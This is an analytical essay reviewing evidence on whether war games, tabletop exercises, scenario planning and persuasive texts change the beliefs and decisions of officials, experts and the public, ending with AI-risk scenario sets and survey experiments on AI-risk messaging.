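Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to President Lyndon Johnson. Robert Johnson, a State Department official who led a 1964 study that included one of the games, thought they probably did. Kempster (1985), in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, reports that Robert Johnson had received assurances that people at the highest levels read his study. Both accounts could be right, since the president might have seen the study's conclusions without hearing much about the game.

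The historian H. R. McMaster, a retired general and former National Security Advisor, has a more cynical explanation. In his view, McNamara and others in the administration used the games to make the Chiefs feel consulted. A Hoover Institution report on a 2024 panel places LeMay and Wheeler at the president's Tuesday lunches, where he made much of his foreign policy. Poole and Andrade contradict this in a more detailed account, writing that the regular guests were McNamara, Rusk and the National Security Advisor, and that no member of the Joint Chiefs became a regular until late 1967. So two of the three regular guests in 1964, McNamara and Bundy, thought the games were biased, and the third, Rusk, had Ball's letter.

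According to the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* (1965), lieutenant colonels, major generals and civilians of similar rank played SIGMA II-65 from 26 to 30 July 1965, while senior officials only discussed a video summary afterwards. On 28 July, during the game, President Johnson announced that he was raising American forces in Vietnam from 75,000 to 125,000.

### From belief to policy

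Johnson might have made the same choice even if he had watched every move of the games. After the air campaign had begun, Ball took his case to him directly. In his *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson*, Ball argued that the bombing would escalate however firmly the government meant to limit it, but the bombing continued.

Officials saw no acceptable alternative. Robert Johnson's study group doubted that bombing would work but could not propose another strategy that would prevent a communist victory. He said policymakers were unwilling to accept a negotiated settlement that would probably lead to the same result. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2c*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, reaches a similar conclusion. Every option that officials gave the president in late 1964 included more pressure on the North, and they rejected withdrawal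 almost without discussing it. The historian Mark Moyar told the Hoover panel that President Johnson expected the war to be awful but feared that defeat would bring down other Asian governments like dominoes.

Suppose an official rates the harm of losing South Vietnam at 100 and the harm of bombing at 10. Bombing is then worth trying if it has more than a 10% chance of working, so he would still favor it after a game lowered his estimate of that chance from 50% to 15%. But the Sigma games also suggested that bombing would lead to a ground war. If he had accepted that too and raised the harm of bombing to 30, a 15% chance would no longer have been enough.

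So for many of the people in charge, the decision did not depend on whether bombing would work, and a better game would probably not have helped. RAND researchers interviewed nearly 150 captured Viet Cong fighters and defectors, and concluded that they were highly motivated and saw the Americans as new colonialists. Mai Elliott, who wrote a history of RAND's work in Vietnam, told the panel that officials ignored those findings as well.

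The two presidents' decision-making didn't help either. McMaster says John F. Kennedy preferred informal discussion to comparing options systematically. Johnson valued consensus and wanted to postpone hard choices until after the November 1964 election. By the time he was ready to decide, support for bombing had hardened over several months.

Schneider thinks that games have the most influence before people have formed an opinion. Her main example is a set of games about a crisis over Berlin that the economist Thomas Schelling ran at Camp David. Schelling recalled decades later that officials in the Kennedy administration referred to them during the real crisis, so the evidence is partly the designer's own memory of how useful his games were. Schneider also mentions Desert Crossing, a 1990s game in which General Anthony Zinni found that rebuilding Iraq after an invasion would be slow and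 very difficult. Planners of the 2003 invasion overlooked it. The game came early enough, but a new administration had since taken over, and the people who needed its lesson had never played it.

### A game that did reach officials

RAND's Baltic game had much more success with its audience. Regnier, in *Preparing for War*, traces how its findings spread. In 2014 and 2015, after Russia annexed Crimea, RAND analysts designed a board game about a Russian invasion of Estonia and Latvia. About 20 players commanded NATO's forces and about 10 commanded Russia's on a paper map, with each turn representing 12 hours. RAND ran the game 24 times, and Russia won every time, in 36 to 60 hours of game time.

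RAND published a 16-page report proposing a force of about seven brigades, including three heavy armoured ones. Its analysts briefed the Pentagon, testified to Congress and played the game with congressional staff and members of NATO's forces. NATO's Secretary General sent the report to every member's ambassador to the alliance. Journalists kept asking him about it, and a member of Congress asked NATO's top commander, Philip Breedlove, how to supply the seven brigades. In July 2016 NATO agreed to station four multinational battalions in Poland and the Baltic states. This was far less than RAND wanted, but it was a clear change of policy.

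Regnier says it is hard to show that the game directly influenced NATO's decision. The Baltic states had been asking for more troops for years, and Latvia's defence minister pointed out that NATO already knew about the problem. A separate exercise by the Center for a New American Security, with 50 senior American and European officials, reached similar conclusions at about the same time but attracted less attention. Regnier notes that its organisers offered general insights rather than firm recommendations.

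RAND's game also favoured a military answer because players couldn't use diplomacy, threaten nuclear retaliation or respond in another region. Critics added that the game left out halts that Russian supply lines would have forced, an objection that gained weight when Russia's advance on Kyiv stalled in 2022. Breedlove warned that a study's findings depend heavily on how its sponsors pose the problem, but he later cited the game when calling for stronger defences.

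The Baltic game supported purchases that many officials already wanted to make, while Sigma indicated that officials' preferred plan would fail. That difference probably did more than the quality of either game to determine whether officials acted. It also gives organisations a reason to manipulate games. PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), a Hoover explainer, says that some have changed rules to influence the outcome or leaked results that suited them.

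Publicity alone isn't enough to make officials act on a war game. Think tanks have run widely reported games about a war over Taiwan, with members of Congress and retired generals among the players, which suggest that the war would quickly use up American munitions. Schneider and Ganz wrote in September 2024 that the United States had not increased its munitions stocks in response.

### What playing does to a player

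*Why Wargaming Works* (Perla and McGrady, 2011) gives the best-known explanation of why games affect people. A reader of a novel briefly believes the story, then sorts fact from fiction. Perla and McGrady think this sorting is weak when the reader doesn't need to act on the story. Players have to act, explain their decisions to the others in the room, take responsibility for them, and live with the results for the rest of the day. Perla and McGrady call the result "synthetic experience" and expect it to stay with players much as real experience does.

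Perla and McGrady's evidence is suggestive at best. They cite an experiment in which students read one of two accounts of how George Washington became president. Those who read the more suspenseful account took longer to confirm that he had been the first president, although they all knew it. Perla and McGrady admit that this "doesn't prove much", and the students were reading a story rather than playing a game.

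They think games should focus less on how likely an event is and more on what it would be like, so that leaders don't dismiss unlikely disasters. That may be good training for a crisis, but it is a poor way to settle a dispute about probability, because knowing how a disaster would feel gives a sceptic no new reason to expect one.

Researchers at the US Naval War College have tested whether games help people learn, using objective measures as well as students' opinions. They followed officers taking two standard courses in which only some instructors used a war game. All the students studied the Second World War battle of Leyte Gulf, and the gaming sections then played it. The researchers tested students' knowledge before the unit and after the case study, and tested the gaming sections again after the game. They concluded that playing increased learning and made students keener on learning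 through games.

This is better evidence than the college's 2019 survey, in which more than 95% of students said the game had value, but it still has gaps. Instructors chose whether to use the game, so the better or more enthusiastic teachers may have ended up in one group. Only the gaming sections took the last test, after spending extra time on the same battle, and an extra seminar might have produced some of the same gain. The study also measured how well officers learned established military concepts. It did not test whether a game can change an expert's view on a disputed question, or whether such a change would last for months.

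### Pandemic exercises, accurate and inaccurate

Even when officials have no war plan to defend, as in exercises about disease and disaster, an exercise may not improve their response. In July 2004 the US Federal Emergency Management Agency ran a hurricane exercise, and Perla and McGrady see little sign that it helped the agency respond to Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

Between January and August 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises about an influenza pandemic that begins in China. In the scenario, 110 million Americans fall ill and 586,000 die. The department's draft report that October described confusion about which agency was in charge, insufficient funding, and shortages of protective equipment that manufacturers could not quickly fill. COVID-19 reached the United States three months later and exposed the same problems.

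Three months was too short to rebuild stockpiles, but Crimson Contagion was not the first warning. In *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames*, Dougherty notes that officials had held several prominent pandemic exercises before COVID-19. Dougherty, a war-gamer who has also worked at the Pentagon, thinks that such games often involve people who already agree with each other and have little connection to anyone with a budget. He also cites Urban Outbreak, a 2019 Naval War College game in which some players' existing beliefs limited what they could learn. These players became argumentative about parts of the scenario that didn't match their own experience, even when other experts in the room vouched for those parts, and then tended to overlook useful resources.

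Stories about biological weapons have had a bigger effect. In the late 1990s President Bill Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, a novel about a bioterrorist attack, and asked intelligence experts whether it was realistic. The White House also ran a war game on the subject in March 1998. After a special cabinet meeting that April, Clinton asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. All three links worked here, but this case had a major advantage over Sigma because the president read the novel himself and nobody had to relay its message to him.

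The best-known exercise on the subject is Dark Winter, which a biodefence centre at Johns Hopkins University and the Washington think tank CSIS held on 22 and 23 June 2001. Former senior officials played the National Security Council during a smallpox attack, with former senator Sam Nunn as president. Nunn later told Congress about "simulated shock, stress, and horror" and said the country was unprepared.

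Perla and McGrady use Dark Winter as their example of a game that got the facts wrong. Its designers assumed that each person with smallpox would infect ten others. Starting from 1,000 cases, that rate produces a million new cases in the third round of infection, while a rate of three would produce 27,000. The designers knew about the problem, but worried that a low rate would falsely reassure people and that a high one would alarm them too much.

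Nunn's main conclusion didn't depend on the number, since a country can be unprepared for 27,000 cases too, but the choice of response did. If smallpox spreads slowly enough, health workers can find each patient's contacts and vaccinate them. If each patient infects ten others, they can't keep up, and vaccinating everyone looks like the only option, even though the vaccine occasionally kills. Designers of other exercises later applied some of Dark Winter's assumptions to different diseases.

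The government did act on smallpox soon afterwards. It bought enough vaccine for the whole population, and in December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a plan to vaccinate soldiers and health workers. The government hoped to vaccinate roughly 500,000 health workers, but only about 40,000 took part. The September 11 attacks, which came eleven weeks after Dark Winter, and the anthrax letters mailed that autumn could easily have led to the same policy without the exercise.

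Dark Winter's vividness seems to have made the players as ready to accept its inflated transmission rate as its sound message, and they had no way to feel the difference. Perla and McGrady suggest that the designers could have frightened them just as much without inflating the rate, by using one or two unexplained cases or a smaller outbreak among pregnant women.

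## Experiments on scenario planning with experts and forecasters

Dark Winter's players saw one smallpox attack with one transmission rate and had nothing to compare it with. Scenario planners try to avoid this problem by testing plans against several futures without predicting which will happen. Government agencies in France and the United States began using the method in the 1950s. It became widely known after Royal Dutch Shell, an early corporate user, coped well with the oil price shock of 1973. By 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American companies said they used it.

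Scenario planning should suit people who disagree about AI, since they can start the discussion without accepting each other's scenarios. But the evidence that it works is thin. The foreign policy think tank fp21, in *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, found robust evidence for forecasting by people and by statistical models, but little for foresight methods such as scenarios. It called this a "yellow light, not a red one", because people in the field have shown little interest in testing their methods.

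### Freight experts and four futures

The fullest field test with experts comes from Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. They ran three workshops to help American transport agencies plan for the next 30 years, using a set of four scenarios. Each scenario had a 12-page brochure and a five-minute fictional newscast from 2 November 2037. The agencies chose the investments to assess, such as highways, rail lines and ports. The experts, whom the organisers picked for their knowledge of the region, included owners of haulage firms, transport executives and government planners. The first two workshops, Studies I and II, went like this:

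1. A few days beforehand, each expert completed an online pretest, saying whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were in that advice.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, keeping a similar mix of shippers, carriers and planners in each group, and sent out the brochures.
3. At the workshop, the 10 to 15 experts who shared a scenario watched its newscast and discussed what the region would need. Each expert then divided 100 points among the investments and vetoed between one and three as wasteful in that future.
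4. The experts answered the pretest questions again.
5. After lunch, everyone watched all the newscasts, heard each group explain its votes, and discussed which investments looked useful in most of the futures.
6. The experts answered the same questions a third time, within a week of the workshop.

| | Study I | Study II |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Washington State's transport department | An American ocean port |
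| Investments | 16 | 15 |
| Judgments that changed after one scenario | 234 of 419 (55.8%) | 288 of 404 (71.3%) |
| Judgments that changed after all the scenarios | 189 of 343 (55.1%) | 198 of 285 (69.5%) |
| Confidence before and after all the scenarios | At the highest level in 158 judgments before and 157 after | Average of 0.811 before and 0.814 after |

(A judgment is one expert's view of one investment. It changed if the advice, the confidence or both changed.)

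In Study I of *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi (2016) report that experts' average confidence barely changed, but individual experts' confidence changed a lot. Fifty-one judgments fell from the highest level of confidence and 50 rose to it. For example, five experts who had been sure that the state should invest in cargo airports in western Washington became less sure or turned against it, while six others became sure about investing in the Columbia and Snake river waterways.

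Advocates of scenario planning often recommend it as a cure for overconfidence, but earlier experiments with students gave conflicting results. Schoemaker (1993) found that business students widened the ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios, which suggests that they became less confident. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology undergraduates to forecast matters such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population decades ahead, and those who read scenarios became more confident than a control group. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because only the second experiment had a control group and because the business students knew more about their subject, having chosen the strategic issues themselves. The freight results support neither finding, at least for experts using several scenarios.

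### Which way the experts moved

The experts' assigned scenarios influenced the direction in which their judgments changed. In Study II, 62 of the changed judgments concerned investments that the expert's own group had voted useful in its scenario, and 39 of these (63%) became more favourable. Another 70 concerned investments that the group had voted wasteful, and 48 of these (69%) became less favourable. About a third of the changes in these two categories therefore went against the scenario. Across all changed judgments, 47% became more favourable and 53% less favourable.

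After using one scenario, experts who began with the highest level of confidence changed about 36% of their judgments in both studies, while experts with less confidence changed roughly three-quarters of theirs. Part of this gap arises because someone already at the top of the scale can't become more confident. The researchers also suggest that experts discount a scenario that conflicts with the future they expect.

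The agencies wanted everyone's advice, so the workshops had no control group. This weakens the 55% and 70% figures as evidence, because people often change their answers when asked the same question twice. Some of the change may also have come from spending a day talking to colleagues, which people could have done at an ordinary meeting.

The finding about direction is stronger, because it comes from comparing judgments within the same workshop and the researchers assigned the scenarios at random. But they used the votes of the same people whose opinions they were tracking to classify investments as useful or wasteful. An expert who has just voted for a rail line in front of the group may support it afterwards to be consistent. The significance tests also treat every judgment as independent, although a few dozen people supplied them all.

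Phadnis and colleagues did not follow up with the experts months later, and they list the effect's duration as a question for future research.

In Study III, at a federal transport agency, 27 experts chose one of four ways to invest for each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings.

| Way of investing | Before | After all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Build specific projects now (least flexible) | 229 (65%) | 176 (50%) |
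| An intermediate option | 53 (15%) | 54 (15%) |
| Give money to regions without choosing projects | 43 (12%) | 81 (23%) |
| Set money aside for the type of infrastructure (most flexible) | 26 (7%) | 40 (11%) |

Considering several futures seems to have made experts more inclined to choose flexible options. However, the questionnaire pointed out how flexible each option was, and after a day of hearing about uncertainty, the experts may have guessed which answer the organisers might like. Half the recommendations were still for the least flexible option. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the experts may have thought America's roads and ports were too run-down to wait.

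### When more detail makes a future seem likelier

Reading a scenario may also change how likely people think it is, which the freight questionnaires did not ask about. Tversky and Kahneman, who used the conjunction rule to explain why every added detail makes a story less probable, tested professional forecasters at a congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were analysts from industry, universities and research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work.

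One group of forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. By the conjunction rule, the second probability cannot be higher than the first. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Forecasters also gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22% by itself and 0.36% when combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

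Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could notice the contradiction. Experts who read a single vivid scenario are in the same position.

Imagining many futures can cause a similar error. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*). In one exercise, he asked experts to imagine various ways in which Canada might break up or Japan's economy might develop. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's *Mind Wide Open*, the experts' probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should when exactly one outcome will happen. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%.

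An invented expert shows why simply correcting the total would not solve the problem.

| Outcome | Before | After imagining the futures | After scaling back to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 70% | 73% | 46% |
| Only Quebec leaves | 20% | 45% | 28% |
| Canada breaks up more widely | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% (before rounding) |

The expert began with a 30% chance of some kind of break-up and ended with about 54%, after only imagining how it could happen. Tetlock's experts also raised their probabilities for events that did not occur, so the exercise made them less accurate.

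Specialists in the subject who drew on many ideas, whom Tetlock calls foxes, were the most prone to the error. Hedgehogs, who see the world through one big theory, mostly avoided it because they dismissed the odd possibilities. Tetlock otherwise found that foxes were the better forecasters. Caplan concludes that it is easy to make people too open-minded.

Caplan does not give the group sizes or say whether Tetlock questioned the experts again later. The result still matters for AI risk, where nobody can list all the outcomes and check that their probabilities add up to 100%. Someone who reads about five routes to catastrophe and gives each 3% has reached a total of 15% without having to compare it with anything.

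### Learning to build scenarios

Tetlock later helped run a much larger and better-controlled experiment, in which scenarios did rather better. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011. Five university teams competed to make the most accurate forecasts of world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012. The organisers called the top 2% of forecasters in the first year "superforecasters".

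In that year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to receive scenario training, probability training or no training. They also randomly assigned participants to work alone, alone while seeing the spread of other people's forecasts, or in online teams. Each course took about 45 minutes.

- The scenario course taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change, telling incoherent stories, and giving probabilities that total more than 100% to outcomes of which only one can happen.
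- The probability course taught people to start from a reference class, meaning how often similar events have happened before. It also taught them to average estimates from different sources and to avoid overconfidence.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened for each possible outcome. Zero is a perfect score and 2 is the worst. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't.

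- If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02.
- If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62.

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 90% and says so can expect an average score of 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18. Claiming to be certain would give an expected score of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.20, which is worse because lower scores are better. Claiming 80% would also give 0.20.

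Both courses improved accuracy over the year, and the probability course improved it more. Mellers and colleagues adjusted their main analysis for the difficulty of the questions each person chose. They also published raw scores for questions open for at least a month, and these suggest when each course helped.

| Average Brier score (lower is better) | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
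|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts in the first week | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Forecasts in the middle two weeks | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Forecasts in the last week | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

(Each figure is a simple average across people working alone, people who saw others' forecasts, and teams.)

Scenario training seems to have helped mostly in the first week after a question opened. By the middle of the forecasting period, untrained forecasters had caught up, perhaps because news reports now suggested possibilities they would earlier have had to imagine. Probability training kept its advantage throughout. In the second year the researchers dropped the scenario course and kept the probability course, and forecasters who took it again did better than those with no training.

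Collins, in *Better forecasting*, finds little evidence that teaching people about their biases improves their decisions, and calls the training a rare exception. The benefit of a single 45-minute session lasted for a forecasting season of eight to ten months, much longer than anyone has followed the players of an AI tabletop exercise. But the forecasters had help remembering the lessons, since they could reread the course at any time and saw their scores as questions closed, after an average of 102 days. Someone forecasting whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 gets no such feedback.

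The tournament measured accuracy rather than agreement. People whose estimates get closer to the truth usually get closer to each other too, but not always. Suppose Ruth gives some event a 40% chance and Omar gives it 4%. After training, Ruth says 30% and Omar says 2%, and the event doesn't happen. Both have become more accurate, but Ruth's estimate has gone from 10 times Omar's to 15 times.

The forecasters also learned to build their own scenarios, asking which other paths exist and whether the probabilities add up, whereas a reader of *AI 2027* gets one carefully argued path. The course warned people against the mistake that Tetlock's experts had made over Canada, and that warning may account for some of the benefit. In the Mont Fleur exercise in South Africa, political opponents wrote the scenarios together, which is closer to what the tournament taught than to a briefing on a finished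 report.

### One story or several for a divided group

These experiments did not measure whether people who disagreed at the start agreed more at the end, but their results suggest that giving everyone the same scenario will probably tilt their opinions in the same direction, which may make the group look more united. But the agreement would depend on which scenario the organiser chose. Officials who read only a story in which AI escapes control would probably move towards restrictions, but they might have moved away from them after a story in which AI progress stalls.

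The tilt could also leave the original disagreement in place. In Istanbul, the forecasters who read about Poland gave an estimate about 3.4 times as high as those who did not. If the Rotterdam story had the same effect on Ruth and Omar, her 6.7% would become about 23% and his 0.56% would become about 1.9%. Both estimates would rise, but hers would still be 12 times his, and the gap in percentage points would more than triple. The real effect could easily differ between them, especially if one of them is very confident, since the freight experts who were surest of their views moved least. The people who define the dispute over AI risk also tend to be sure of their views.

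Giving different scenarios to different people should push their opinions apart, at least for a while. In Study II, 63% of the changed judgments became more favourable when the expert's group had found the investment useful, compared with 31% when the group had found it wasteful. Two randomly chosen halves of a committee could therefore start with the same mix of opinions and disagree after considering different scenarios.

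The afternoon session, in which everyone considered all the scenarios, should have brought the two halves partly back together, though Phadnis and colleagues do not report whether it did. Their figures for Study III suggest that the experts as a whole agreed less after the workshop. Two recommendations picked at random had about a 47% chance of favoring the same way of investing before the workshop and a 34% chance after it. This is a rough measure, because it mixes all 13 types of infrastructure, and the experts may have agreed more about some of them. But the drop fits the purpose of using several scenarios, which is to loosen people's attachment to a single plan.

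Agreement may still come more easily afterwards, because people can support a flexible option without sharing a view of the future. Someone who expects a boom in rail freight and someone who expects a slump can both vote to give a region money now and choose the projects later. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly look for policies that help whichever worldview is correct. The weakness of a flexible option is that it postpones the dispute until the region has to choose a project.

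### The AI scenario sets

Several organisations have written sets of AI scenarios for officials. *The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, offers five scenarios with two endings each. One scenario is a plateau, in which AI progress slows. In another, AI systems automate their own improvement, which ends in either shared abundance or the loss of human control.

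The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and narrowed them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. The answers to these questions can be combined in 512 ways. The team discarded combinations that it thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised these after feedback from 20 experts. The arms race story originally ended in open conflict, but some reviewers thought a long standoff was also possible, so the team wrote an ending for each.

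The team considered giving each scenario a probability but decided against it, so readers can keep their own estimates. The set is not a sample of likely futures, though some readers may treat it as one. For instance, the team left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because it considered misuse more relevant to policymakers, not because it thought these futures unlikely. Counting the bad endings would therefore be a poor way to estimate the risk.

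The team is also working on a dashboard that links the scenarios to indicators such as world economic output and unemployment. This could be more useful to a divided group than the stories themselves, because people could agree in advance on what would show that one future is arriving rather than another. The approach resembles the 2023 collaboration's search for cruxes. The plateau scenario already looks less likely than when the team published it, since it has progress flattening by late 2026.

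The Centre for Future Generations' grant pages, *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*, say that the scenarios "have already influenced thinking" among officials at the OECD, the European Commission and national governments, but give no measurement to support this. A final report from July 2026 describes interactive sessions with such officials, whose questions helped the team update the scenarios. It does not mention asking the officials for their views before and after, so it documents only their influence on the scenarios.

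There is slightly more evidence from the British government's science office, GO-Science, which says that departments across government have widely used its 2023 scenarios. That shows demand for them. The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* explains that GO-Science also commissioned research into how the public perceived the scenarios, but that is a separate question from whether officials who plan with them come to agree.

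The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, tried out its AI scenarios at an event in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. It held the event with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The roughly 30 participants included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. The scenarios ranged from AI that stops improving to an uncontrollable superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Cass-Beggs and da Mota summarise the day in *AI National Security Scenarios*.

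Participants discussed a controllable superintelligence that belonged only to the United States, and then the same one belonging only to China. In the American version, some thought that "all problems might disappear", while others worried about nuclear war, a military coup and extreme concentrations of wealth. In the Chinese version, nobody identified any benefits, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Several explained that the United States was Canada's ally. Since the technology was identical, much of the difference seems to have come from views participants already held.

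Participants agreed more in the closing session, where many wanted international monitoring of AI capabilities, incident reporting systems, and whistleblower protection. They noted that these would be useful in most of the futures. But the summary includes no pretest or posttest. Much of it also comes from a background paper that participants received before the workshop, and it doesn't necessarily reflect every participant's views, so it is hard to tell which conclusions the discussion produced. The organisers deliberately set aside the question of how likely each scenario was, so participants did not have to estimate it.

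Both think tanks ended up looking for policies that work in many futures. The European team tested more than 40 policies against its five scenarios, and the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* lists the 20 that did well in all of them. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call these "no regrets" policies but think they may not be enough. They also describe "necessary bets", which may matter in only one future, such as an international agreement that could prevent anyone from creating superintelligence until there is enough evidence that people can control it.

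They argue that governments may have to pursue both kinds at once, because there might be no time to prepare a necessary bet after its scenario has begun. A sceptic could reply that the bets for five different futures would be expensive, and that some would conflict. For example, they recommend removing regulatory barriers so that businesses adopt AI faster, in case AI progress stalls, but this would fit poorly with limits on how much of society AI may automate. Choosing between them requires judging which future is more likely, and the group was already divided on that question.

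## Experiments on arguments and stories about AI risk

The think tanks that gave AI scenarios to officials did not measure the officials' beliefs before and after. Researchers who study public opinion have given short texts about AI risk to thousands of people and compared their answers. These experiments come closer than any workshop to isolating the effect of the material. But nearly all the readers were members of the public, most of them recruited online, and they usually answered within minutes of reading.

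### One victim or many

One experiment gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of a chemical weapon. Each story had two versions of similar length and tone, one that followed an individual victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The researchers asked participants how concerned they were about AI risks before and after reading.

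Every story raised concern, but the versions with an individual victim raised it significantly more. Readers also found those versions more vivid. Based on their analysis, the researchers attribute the extra concern to that vividness.

This design comes close to presenting one claim in two forms, but the statistical version was not a framework of premises that a critic could dispute one by one. The researchers also measured concern rather than probability estimates, and two readers can both become more worried about deepfakes while disagreeing as much as before.

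Existential risk is harder to present through individual victims because it has none yet. Three of the four stories came from news reports. Readers found the fourth most compelling, an invented future in which an AI-designed nerve agent harms one person. The Rotterdam story needs rewriting because it has a shipping group and two corrupt contractors but nobody for the reader to care about.

### Present harms and future catastrophes

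"Concrete" can describe the form of a message or its subject. The Rotterdam story is concrete in form, but it describes a catastrophe that nobody has experienced. A plain sentence about losing your job to AI is concrete in subject because job loss is familiar, even though the sentence has no plot.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, use the word in the second sense. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times.

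Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, and worst or second-worst with most demographic groups. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They think underestimating exponential growth makes *AI 2027* feel unrealistic to the public, despite its media attention.

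The results give little evidence that telling a story makes a message more effective. The theme mattered more than the style, and one of the weakest messages was a very short story in which an AI therapist made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, the mental health theme would have scored average instead of poorly.

Respondents have to call one of each four messages the least compelling, even if they find all 18 alarming, so the method can rank messages but can't show whether any of them changed anyone's mind. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI policy, and they wanted to know what would mobilise voters. In their focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected the worry with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain, which suggests that even the best theme has limits.

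Critics of existential risk warnings worry that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people that tested this. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

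The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that participants in the United States and Britain worried more about present harms, such as biased decisions and job losses, than about catastrophe, whatever they read. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms.

That is encouraging for anyone trying to bring together people who fear extinction and critical scholars who point to surveillance and bias, since readers can apparently worry about both. But the scholars' complaint is also about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open whether existential risk takes funding, expertise and regulators' time from other problems. An official drafting a single bill may have to choose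 which concern to address.

### Fear, hope and support for regulation

Johanna, an Oxford master's student, randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read an article explaining how very powerful AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article focused on the dangers, another focused on promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

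The frightening article raised readers' estimates of existential risk from AI the most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers gave the risk the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who gave the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. Readers found this article less credible, which limited its effect.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences between them were too small to distinguish from chance. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, apparently because they were more likely to think that regulation would work. The frightening article most increased support for a proposed six-month pause in some AI development.

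Readers of the hopeful and the frightening articles rated the danger differently but supported regulation to a similar extent, so people in this experiment didn't need to agree about the risk to agree on policy. This is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests, because each tone had only one article, and some other feature of the articles might explain the result. Johanna also warns that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

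### When readers also see the counterarguments

None of these experiments tested whether the new opinions would hold up against a counterargument. The closest thing to such a test came about by accident in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, which describes four surveys of about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the largest. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated it, and estimated the probability again.

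In the first survey, most people who changed their estimates lowered them, often after calling the argument fairly compelling. The researchers suspected that the counterarguments printed below the argument were the cause, so they removed the counterarguments from later rounds.

| | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Did not change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| With counterarguments (40 people) | 7 (18%) | 21 (53%) | 12 (30%) |
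| Without counterarguments (largest survey) | 20% | 15% | 65% |

Without counterarguments, the arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points. If people who changed their minds were equally likely to go either way, a split as lopsided as 21 to 7 would occur in about one in 80 surveys, and one as lopsided as the largest survey's 20% to 15% in about one in 15. The evidence for the downward shift is therefore stronger than for the upward one, even though it comes from far fewer people.

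The researchers compared different surveys rather than randomly assigning people to see or not see the counterarguments. People also moved by different amounts depending on whether they answered with a slider, buttons or a text box, and AI Impacts describes the project as "small and scrappy". Still, the most likely reading is that the same arguments moved people one way when they stood alone and the other way when a few lines of criticism followed, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to win agreement with a briefing.

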